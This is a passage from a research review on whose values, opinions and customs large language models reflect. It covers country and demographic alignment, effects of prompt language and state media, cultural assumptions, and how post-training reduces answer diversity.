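Earlier models leaned much the same way. Atari and colleagues (2023) gave GPT models the World Values Survey and other psychological tests, and found that the answers resembled those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, which psychologists call WEIRD. Tao and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to five versions of GPT and 112 countries. QOSHE's *The 3 AI Problem* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which GPT's answers were close to those of English-speaking Protestant societies and differed from opinions common in the Philippines and Nigeria.

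The slant also appeared before developers relied heavily on preference tuning. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) looks back at GPT-3 in 2021, before extensive fine-tuning. When GPT-3 reworked texts from other cultures, it could replace or even reverse their values, making the texts more American in outlook. Preference tuning may strengthen such a slant, but it can't be the only source.

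Newer models are closer to people's answers on average. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5 and the older multilingual model Aya 23 had lower averages than the rest and scored particularly low for a number of countries. Most of the improvement had already happened by GPT-4, whose average is not far below GPT-5's, and countries such as Egypt and Myanmar still score lowest. GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself on religion and democracy, giving answers on both sides of the same issue, while the other models were fully consistent.

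Like the GPT versions that Tao and colleagues studied, the 25 models from 2026 in The Economist's results mostly lean towards self-expression but differ on secular values. This suggests that it is easier to predict how tolerant and individualist a model's answers will be than how religious or traditional they will be.

### Who within a country

Country averages can't show which people within a country a chatbot resembles. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared commercial models with 50,116 people who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024, in 29 European countries and Israel. The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. (One of the ten is Mistral Medium 3.5 entered a second time, with a different reasoning setting.) The researchers asked each model 47 questions on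 values and opinions, 20 times each and in English, and used its most common answer. For each person and question,

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

and a person's score is the average over the questions.

Average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 often chose the middle of the scale, which distance-based scoring rewards, so these scores are not a good way to rank how well the models represent Europeans.

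The models could reply in their own words, and some often declined to choose. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no usable answer 21% of the time, compared with 1% for DeepSeek V4. Wightman and colleagues excluded the eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, so the comparison omits some of the questions on which people disagree most.

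The gaps between groups were similar across models, so the researchers averaged each gap across the models. The last column converts each gap into steps on a five-point scale.

| Closer to the models | Further from the models | Gap in score | Gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Sweden | People in Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 0.45 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People most comfortable with their household income | People least comfortable with it | 0.0385 | 0.19 |
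| Women | Men | 0.0095 | 0.05 |

These gaps are modest, but most run in the same direction. Scores rose with education, income and interest in politics. They were lower for religious people, the unemployed and people who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority. Countries in Scandinavia and central Europe were closest to the models, and some in the Balkans and the Baltic region were furthest away.

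People living on farms or in the countryside were closer to the models than people in cities were. Both the people who spent the most time online and those who spent the least were closer than average. These results don't fit the idea that chatbots reflect the urban, online people who wrote much of their training text.

Country of residence alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, which was at least as much as all 15 social characteristics combined. When the researchers reweighted the respondents to give every country a similar social mix, the spread between countries barely changed, so the gaps don't come from differences such as one country having more graduates than another. Country and social characteristics together explained 28% to 43% of the variation, so more than half of it was between people from the same country with the same recorded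 characteristics.

Political leaning within a country overlaps with these divisions. Rozado found that models' answers to questionnaires lean left of centre. Wightman and colleagues suggest that religious people may score lower because they more often hold traditional or conservative views. Most models either refuse to answer the survey's questions about gender equality and gay people's rights or answer in favour of equal rights. But models also resembled richer people more than poorer ones, which "left-wing" describes poorly. They may be better described as sharing the social attitudes of the educated middle class.

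### The language of the question

A chatbot may give an answer closer to a Chinese or German viewpoint when a user writes in Chinese or German, even if the user hasn't asked for that viewpoint. Liu and colleagues translated their prompts into eight languages and compared the answers with survey responses from ten countries, each surveyed only in the language of the prompt. Translating the prompt brought the answers closer to the country's survey responses in over 82% of 240 comparisons.

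For China, the average score over the eight models rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. Telling the models in English to answer as someone from China raised it to 0.836, so the language alone had about as much effect as an explicit instruction. For Germany, both methods raised the score from 0.841 to 0.861. These changes are fairly small compared with the 0.11 difference between DeepSeek-R1's scores for the United States and Egypt.

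Durmus and colleagues found no such benefit in 2023 when they translated questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. They tested only one model and read its answers from token probabilities, so either the newer models or the different method could explain the disagreement. Han and Liu's *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models* supports the newer result. They gave 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and the answers clustered by language more than by model.

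Text in a language may reflect what a government wants people to read, as well as the customs and opinions of the language's speakers. For *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 open-ended questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants read the replies in pairs, unlabelled and translated into one language, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the reply to the Chinese prompt 75% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance.

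The researchers repeated the comparison on larger models, using a model instead of human judges. It judged the Chinese-prompted reply more favourable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The effect also appeared with questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. These percentages measure how often one reply was more favourable, not by how much, so a slight difference that appeared every time would score 100%.

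To find out where the difference comes from, Waight and colleagues first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They looked for long passages that matched either newspaper articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department or articles from an official study app. About 3.1 million documents matched. That is 1.64% of the total, and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, as many as 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere on the web.

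The companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models for signs of the same material. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

The next experiment tested whether such text can change a model's answers. The researchers continued training Llama 2, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text, and then gave it standard post-training in English. Even after this post-training, the version trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but one version trained on 64,000 of these articles answered that it is a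 democratic country and not an autocracy. Ordinary Chinese web text pushed answers in the same direction but less strongly, so Chinese text in general accounts for some of the effect and state scripts add to it.

Other countries show a similar pattern to China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of one language, and compared models' answers about each government in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The researchers also found the pattern when they repeated the test on newer models, with a correlation of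 −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the model-evaluation company Vals AI, put hundreds of sensitive questions about China to models that were current in October 2026. It scored each written reply from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean", which covers agreement with official positions, praise of the government and support for its authority. Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, but the differences between languages were much larger in Chinese models.

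The developer's country therefore matters more for questions about the Chinese government than it seemed to on the map of world values. The six models with the strongest lean were all Chinese, though their answers did not always favour the government. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed documented abuses. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed the official position instead.

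Ozerov also suggested that language has an effect because a model might use Chinese as a clue to who is asking and tailor its answer to that person. To test this, he kept the questions the same and added a line saying that a company in a particular country was using the model. Some models were more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. This explanation is compatible with the one based on training data, since a model would have to learn in training what a reader in China would expect.

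### Which patterns survive a change of method

The differences between countries are fairly robust. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options or changed the worked examples in the prompt, each model's country scores still correlated with the original ones at 0.966 or higher. Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey instead, partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and published results during training. Their test used different questions and a different score, and richer, more Western populations were still closer to the models.

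How much the country matters depends on what counts as a value. Wightman and colleagues repeated their analysis on 21 questions that describe a person with a particular goal or trait and ask how similar the respondent is to that person. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium, country explained much less of the variation on these abstract questions than on the full set, which includes topics such as climate change and trust in institutions. Two people can share basic values but disagree about policy, so a model may be close to both of them on the abstract questions but to only one of them on the full set.

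Exact positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map are less reliable, because they depend on one set of questions. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods (2016), who warn that the World Values Survey's value scales don't support meaningful comparisons outside advanced post-industrial democracies. A chatbot's distance from Sweden is therefore easier to interpret than its distance from Egypt.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 300,000 real conversations instead of using questionnaires. The Decoder reports that Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and was more rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often questioned assumptions and corrected details. People may bring different problems to a chatbot in different languages, so the cause of these differences is harder to identify than in an experiment with translated questions.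 We also can't infer much about a model's position on religion or politics from its warmth or rigour.

Language has therefore affected survey answers, open-ended replies judged by people, and ordinary conversations, but the size of the effect is less certain. The gap between simplified and traditional Chinese was small in Ozerov's open-ended test but much larger in multiple choice. When he forced models to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what answer they were expected to give.

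## Whose customs and everyday norms do chatbots assume?

A model may be able to describe Punjabi and Yoruba weddings correctly, yet describe a white dress and a tiered cake when asked what a wedding looks like. Most benchmarks name a country in the question, so they test what a model knows about customs rather than which customs it assumes. To test its assumptions, researchers have to ask questions that don't name a country.

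### Questions that name no country

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The 1,320 questions covered 66 subjects and included "What traditional dances exist?" and "What is the role of neighbors?" The researchers translated the questions into 24 languages, put a placeholder where the name of a place would go, and told the models to choose the place themselves. Another model then listed the countries each reply referred to, and it was right for 98% of the 264 replies that the researchers checked by hand.

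Models mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official. The share of such answers ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. It varied even more by language, from 83% in Assamese to 31% in English, although English is an official language in dozens of countries. The more text a language has on the web, the more countries the models mentioned when replying in it (a rank correlation of 0.84).

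When the models mentioned foreign countries, they repeatedly named the same few. Five of the eight models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and Gemini mentioned both equally often. The English replies mentioned Japan 2,893 times, the United States 2,028 times and India 695 times. The ranking varied somewhat by subject. The United States overtook Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history.

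This differs from the earlier finding by Wang, Jiao and colleagues, in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, that GPT models often answered questions in other languages with holidays, songs and values from English-speaking culture. Newer models may rely more on the language of the question, but the instruction to choose a place probably affects their answers too. A person told to pick any country for a question about traditional dances might also pick Japan because it is a vivid, well-known example, without assuming that the questioner lives there. The newer study has no human answers for comparison. It shows which countries models use as stock examples, which is only part of what they assume about a user who asks, for example, what to wear to a funeral.

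The researchers compared eight base models with their post-trained versions, in English only, to find out when the concentration appears. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight pairs, from an average of 148 to 341, while mentions of the United States rose in four pairs and fell in the other four. The post-trained models named more places in total, but in seven of the eight pairs they spread their mentions less evenly.

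The intermediate versions of the Olmo models are public, so each stage of post-training can be examined separately. The table shows how often each version mentioned Japan and the United States in its answers to the 1,320 questions.

| Model | Country | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |
| | United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |
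| Olmo 3 7B Think | Japan | 35 | 453 | 386 |
| | United States | 186 | 213 | 289 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| | United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
| | United States | 216 | 390 | 368 |

Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. The later stages, which include preference tuning, raised mentions of Japan in two models and lowered them in the other two, so preference tuning is not the main source of this tendency, at least in the Olmo family. The example answers are a more likely source. Other models often write those examples, so a model could learn to favour the same countries as the model that wrote its examples, but Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not examine the examples to check this.

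The base models needed a different prompt, with worked examples. Even then, the Olmo 3 base model gave no usable answer to 608 of the 1,320 questions, which lowers its counts for every country. The change of prompt doesn't seem to explain the result, because the preference for Japan and the United States largely remained when the researchers gave three finished Olmo models the base models' prompt.

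### What models know when the question names a country

BLEnD is a benchmark of everyday knowledge, with questions such as "What is the most common snack for school children in the U.S.?" adapted to each place. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 33 combinations of language and place for an open competition. For each added combination, at least five local people supplied answers without using search engines or chatbots. In the short-answer version, a program checks whether a model's reply matches one of theirs, allowing for differences such as accent marks and word endings.

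On the newly added questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, averaged 59.5% with a simple prompt, the same as the top-ranked team in the competition. It scored 85.2% on Singapore in English but only 31.2% on Morocco in Arabic. Using the local language helped for France (78.6% in French and 67.4% in English) and hurt for Ireland (41% in Irish and 60% in English). On Japan, GPT-4.1 scored 54% in English, lower than its English scores for Egypt and Ireland. It wasn't one of the eight models in the Japanese-culture study, but the result suggests that models can favour a country as an example without knowing it especially well.

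Exact matching marks some reasonable answers wrong, so these scores probably understate what the models know. Multiple-choice scores probably overstate it, because picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one. Ousidhoum and colleagues also warn that some models may have been trained on the original BLEnD questions, which have been public since 2024. CulturalBench, another multiple-choice test, covers 45 regions with human-written questions. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues report that models in the 2025 CulturalBench study fell far short of human performance, particularly on under-represented regions.

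A chatbot's knowledge of what people eat is easier to test than its knowledge of what they would find rude. NormAd, by Rao and colleagues, tests knowledge of etiquette with 2,615 short stories covering 75 countries. A model judges whether the behaviour in each story is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. One version of the prompt states a specific rule, another gives a country and a broad value, and a third gives only the country. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the third should show how much a model depends on being told the rule.

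Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ran the test on two recent models in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 92.8% when the prompt included the rule to 65.3% when it gave only the country, and GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 89.5% to 55.9%. Much of this drop comes from the design of the test. For about 30% of the stories, the right answer is "neither" because the designers paired the story with an unrelated culture's rule, which doesn't apply to it. When the prompt leaves out the rule, the model can't tell that it is irrelevant, and Gemini got none of these stories right.

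Singh and colleagues therefore also used only the stories to which the rule does apply, and made the models answer yes or no. Converted to percentages, and averaged over acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, both models got about 98% with the rule. With only the country, Gemini still got 94%, while GPT-5.6 Luna got 78%. So Gemini loses little when it has to supply the rule itself, and the original score made its knowledge look much worse than it is. (Some of these judgments may need no local knowledge, since some behaviour is rude almost anywhere.)

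### Noticing a custom in the middle of a task

Users ask chatbots for help with a party or an email, and rarely to judge a story about etiquette. They may not know that their plan breaks a local custom. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a cultural section that tests for this. It covers 20 sensitivities in each of ten countries and hides each one in five ordinary requests, written in the local language and selected by two native speakers. In Türkiye, for example, throwing bread away is disrespectful, and the user asks for help with a larger task that includes discarding bread. Other sensitivities include giving chrysanthemums in France, where they signify death, and writing name tags in red ink in South Korea.

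A model scores when its reply explicitly recognises the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 76.1% of relevant replies, Claude Opus 4.6 in 72.7%, GPT-5.4 in 64.4%, Grok 4.20 in 25.4% and Llama 4 Maverick in 11.5%. Averaged over ten leading models, the rate was 69.5% for the United States, 38.5% for Türkiye and 37.7% for India. Part of that gap may come from language, because prompts in English raised the scores for the non-European languages. Training a model for a particular country did not close the gap. Most of the 27 local models scored below 15%, and several scored zero.

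The most useful comparison tests the same customs in two settings. The ten leading models recognised the planned mistake 83.2% of the time when a short question was mainly about it, but 49.9% of the time when it was a detail in a larger request. Every model did worse in the second setting. Since the customs were the same, missing knowledge can't explain the drop; the models often knew the custom but didn't apply it unprompted. The score may exaggerate the problem a little, because a reply that suggested different flowers without mentioning the taboo would get no credit.

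### One question in eight languages

The language of a question is a clue to which customs the user has in mind, and models can follow it even when the prompt says where the user is from. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) gives the example of a question about literature from a user whom the prompt identifies as British. The model answers Shakespeare when asked in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish.

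The researchers looked for the source of this behaviour by reading off a model's provisional answer at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, answers typical of the country associated with the prompt's language became much more common in the later layers, at about the point where the answer settled. For every country except Algeria, the rise was steepest when the question was in that country's language. This fits the idea that the model infers the user's culture from the language, although the researchers did not alter the layers to test whether this causes the final answer.

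They measured the inconsistency with 391 multiple-choice items based on BLEnD, with the country names removed, in eight languages. Their score is a version of Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In this agreement score, each language counts as a rater, 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Three open models scored between 0.309 and 0.581. Stating a nationality in the prompt raised the scores by only 0.015 to 0.037 on average.

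Their remedy, C-3PO, trains a model to give consistent answers across languages. The model answers each question in all eight languages, and the most common answer becomes the preferred one if at least two languages share it and there is no tie. DPO then trains the model to favour that answer over the others in every language. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Model | Agreement across languages (κ) | Answers that match a stated nationality | BLEnD accuracy for the eight training countries |
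|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.309 → 0.405 | 42.4% → 43.2% | 62.7% → 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 → 0.484 | 49.9% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 → 0.658 | 58.4% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

All three models became more consistent, but Llama's scores fell by about seven points for following the user's nationality and about eight for cultural knowledge. A variant with a softer form of consensus recovered most of these losses. Scores can fall as consistency rises because a model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in all eight languages is perfectly consistent. The consensus answers leaned towards the United States by up to 4.1 percentage points more than the untrained models' answers, but the trained models did not show this increase.

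The problem is harder when the prompt states no nationality. A Korean speaker and a Greek speaker who ask what people eat at New Year probably want different answers, but training for agreement pushes the model to give them the same one. Resck and colleagues accept that adapting to the language is often appropriate then, and recommend consistency training only when the prompt makes the user's culture explicit. Yet the agreement scores in the table come from prompts without a nationality. When the prompt stated a nationality, the gain from training was smaller, between about 0.05 and 0.09.

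### Writing with AI suggestions

When an Indian writes in English, the language gives a model little clue to their culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied the consequences in an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The others wrote unaided.

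Until the text gave it an Indian context, GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. After that, it offered Indian suggestions. In a preliminary check, it behaved much the same with or without an instruction to give American suggestions.

The suggestions saved Indians 35% of their time and Americans 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. But Indians took more of their text from the suggestions (53%, compared with 42% for Americans) and gained less speed from each one they accepted.

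The suggestions also made the two groups' writing more alike. The average score for similarity in meaning between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, a small-to-medium effect of 0.44 standard deviations. With suggestions, Indian writing moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing moved 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing, but the evidence that Indian writing moved further is fairly weak. The significance tests also overstate the certainty because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although the same 118 people wrote all the texts.

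A second analysis used a simple classifier to predict which country a writer came from. Its accuracy was 90.6% on texts written without suggestions and 83.5% on texts written with them. On the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, close to the 55% it would get by always guessing the larger group. The emails were not about food or festivals, so the suggestions seem to have changed style as well as subject matter. Grammar correction is unlikely to explain the drop, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

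Evidence that the suggestions changed people's choices is weaker. No unaided Indian chose sushi as a favourite food, while three of the 36 who had suggestions did. Indian public figures appeared in 13 of 24 unaided texts and 16 of 36 assisted ones, and the share who wrote about Christmas barely differed between the two groups. The difference is easier to see in texts on the same subject. One unaided essay on Diwali describes worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. An assisted one also mentions lamps, but adds family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth, which would suit almost any festival.

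Agarwal and colleagues recruited their Indian participants through an English-language site for paid online tasks. Those participants may know American culture better than most Indians do, so the experiment could understate the effect on other users.

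## Does preference tuning narrow the range of answers?

A finished chatbot usually gives less varied answers than its base model, and on questions of opinion the loss can be large. The cause is harder to establish, because most studies compare only the first and last versions of a model, and preference tuning is just one of the steps in between. In the few studies that test a model after every step, supervised fine-tuning often removes at least as much variety as preference tuning.

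### The first comparison of base and tuned models

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared base models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with versions the companies had tuned on human feedback. The base models' answers to Pew survey questions were closest to those of lower-income people, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models gave answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes.

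That description roughly fits the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, most of whom were young and had a college degree. Almost none were over 65, and the tuned models represented that age group poorly. But the base models did too, and no contractor had rated them, so the choice of raters can't be the whole explanation. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the same groups as the base models, which suggests that tuning on human feedback doesn't always move a model towards liberals.

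OpenAI's text-davinci-003, tuned with reinforcement learning, also gave far more concentrated answers than people do. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, even on questions that split the public, and did so for approval of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether such answers exaggerated some group's views or resembled nobody's. They sharpened each political group's real answers until the most popular option had nearly all the weight, then compared the model's answers with both the original and sharpened versions. The model's answers had moved towards the sharpened views of liberals and moderates, so it was giving those groups' most popular answer as if everyone in them agreed.

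These results show the effect of post-training as a whole. Some of the tuned models were trained by supervised imitation and others by reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the comparison which step caused the effect.

### Following one model through its training

Olmo 3 allows a closer look, because its intermediate versions are public. For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras ran 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing stories. Each version answered every prompt 16 times. Another program converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and the researchers calculated

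semantic variety = 1 − average similarity between pairs of answers

where two answers with the same embedding have a similarity of 1. Sixteen answers that all mean the same thing therefore score about 0.

The Think and Instruct models both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. Think learns from examples that two other models wrote, while Instruct's examples come from a wider range of sources. The six RL-Zero models skip the first two stages and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a rounded percentage of the base model's variety. PRISM is a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, many of them about values and disputed topics. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception.

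| Model and task | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93 |
| Think, PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |
| RL-Zero, PRISM | none | none | −5 | 95 |
| Think, TruthfulQA | −66 | −13 | 0 | 21 |
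| Instruct, TruthfulQA | −8 | −48 | −12 | 33 |

On PRISM, both finished models lost more than three-quarters of the base model's variety, mostly before preference tuning began. The estimated number of clearly different answers among the 16 fell from 4.6 to 1.6. The wording became more varied over the same stages, so the finished models expressed similar content in many different ways.

The training data probably matters a good deal, because Think and Instruct use the same methods in the same order but lose variety at different points. The best evidence comes from Instruct's supervised fine-tuning, which started from the Think model after its own supervised fine-tuning rather than from the base model. Only 38% of the original variety was left by then, and training on broader examples raised this to 62%. So the same method that had reduced variety in Think partly restored it when the examples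 changed. On PRISM the recovery was much smaller, from about 25% to 35%.

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle this by changing the number of models writing the examples and keeping everything else fixed. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the training data determines the collapse, or at least when it happens and how sharp it is, since Think and Instruct end up with about the same variety. Their comparison fits that conclusion but can't prove it, because the two models also differ in their starting points and in the kinds of task their examples cover.

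Even if the data explains the narrowing, preference tuning may still have contributed indirectly. The models that wrote the examples, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, had been through their own post-training. If preference tuning had narrowed their answers, Olmo would have picked up some of that narrowness by imitating them, and it would appear in the table under supervised fine-tuning.

Another reason DPO reduced variety so little in Think is that it could remove only what the earlier stage had left. DPO removed 4 of the remaining 38 points in Think (about a tenth) and 23 of the remaining 62 in Instruct (more than a third). On TruthfulQA, Instruct had kept nearly all its variety before DPO, which then removed about half of the original amount.

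RL-Zero's high figures are weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because RL-Zero's rewards were for things like correct mathematics, working code and following instructions, while RLHF's reward comes from people's preferences. RL-Zero's rewards barely affected how the models answered questions about values. When GPT-4.1 mini compared replies to PRISM prompts, it chose those of the RL-Zero models over the base model's only 52–63% of the time, against 91% for Instruct and 94% for Think. Kirk and colleagues (2024), cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), tested RLHF more directly. They found that it reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

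Karouzos and colleagues ruled out one other possible cause, the reasoning that Think writes before it answers. When they made the finished model skip this step, its accuracy fell on many tasks, but its answers to PRISM prompts were almost as similar to one another as before.

The 78% fall in semantic variety may not match the loss of viewpoints, because replies for and against gun control may have similar embeddings when they discuss the same subject. The researchers also used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers agreed with or contradicted each other, on a scale where scores above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers to the same prompt still contradicted each other more than they agreed, which could mean that it expressed different positions or that it was incoherent.

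### Which opinions go missing

Researchers have to look at the content of the answers to find out what kind of opinion disappears. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) did so for six open base models from Google, Meta and Mistral and their post-trained versions. They wanted to see whether social scientists could use the models as stand-ins for survey respondents.

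Their first study used 450 prompts that gave the model an identity and an attitude, such as a Democrat who dislikes Republicans, and asked it to complete a sentence giving its opinion of that group. On the same prompts, about 40% of the tuned models' replies contained moral commentary, compared with about 1% of the base models'. Two-thirds of the tuned models' replies included remarks from the standpoint of an AI assistant.

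The researchers then told the tuned models not to editorialise, to make the comparison fairer. About a third of the base models' replies were negative about the group in question, in line with the third of prompts that specified dislike, compared with 9% of the tuned models' replies. The tuned models were also about 20 percentage points less likely to give an opinion that fitted the attitude in the prompt, with the widest gap for dislike. The difference in negativity disappeared when the researchers asked the same characters about cargo shorts instead of people. Post-training had made the models reluctant to be rude about groups of people, but not to criticise in general.

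In the second study, models gave four words describing the supporters of each American party, a task 1,322 people had done in earlier research. The researchers dropped one pair of models that couldn't do it. Tuned models followed the instructions better, but their words were more positive and less extreme than people's. People and base models used more negative words for Republicans than for Democrats, and this gap was much smaller in the tuned models. Tuned models came closer to people on other measures, such as how often they described a party by its social groups. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is always better for this work.

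A developer may well regard fewer insults as a success, but the change removes the behaviour that a researcher studying hostility between parties needs to observe. As in OpinionQA, the comparison covers all of post-training rather than preference tuning alone, and Lyman and colleagues point out that developers teach refusals mainly by including them in the supervised examples.

### Describing a range of views without reproducing it

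A model that always gives the same answer may still contain information about other answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this with 100 OpinionQA questions in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of 100 imaginary respondents, including details such as age, income and party, and collected one answer from each. They also asked it to estimate, in a single call, the percentage of the public that would choose each option.

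GPT-4o's estimates were much closer to Pew's results than the simulated respondents' pooled answers were, with a total variation distance of 0.22 compared with 0.46, where 0 is a perfect match. Giving the simulated respondents the characteristics of the people who had actually answered each question didn't help (0.48). Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's estimates were worst, they were closer to the public's answers than the simulated respondents were.

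The researchers also put the same question to the same imaginary respondent 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of question and respondent. Although we would expect one real person to be this consistent, each respondent's description fits thousands of people who disagree among themselves.

The gap between describing and answering also matters for Liu and colleagues' country scores, which came from percentages that the models wrote out.

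Jang and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three small models on simple random choices, such as flipping a fair coin or picking one of five options with stated probabilities. After tuning, the average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5. Mistral's developer describes its post-training as supervised fine-tuning with no RLHF, so a model can lose this ability without RLHF. Further training alone doesn't explain the loss, because a version of Qwen with extensive extra training on computer code, but no instruction tuning, did slightly better than the base model.

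For OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, the researchers could test every stage:

| Version of OLMo 2 | Average distance from the requested distribution |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

They then subtracted the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from those of the supervised version, and added varying amounts of the difference to the base model. Adding the full difference raised the distance to 0.317, and adding 125% of it raised the distance to 0.410, about as high as DPO had. This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning causes some of the damage by itself. The tests involve coins and numbers, though, and a model that does badly on them may not be equally narrow in its answers about politics.

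### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching chatbots does little to help people find views that one model leaves out, because different models give similar answers even to open-ended requests. They saw this similarity as a long-term threat to human creativity. Their main example was the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", for which the models' responses supposedly fell into just two clusters.

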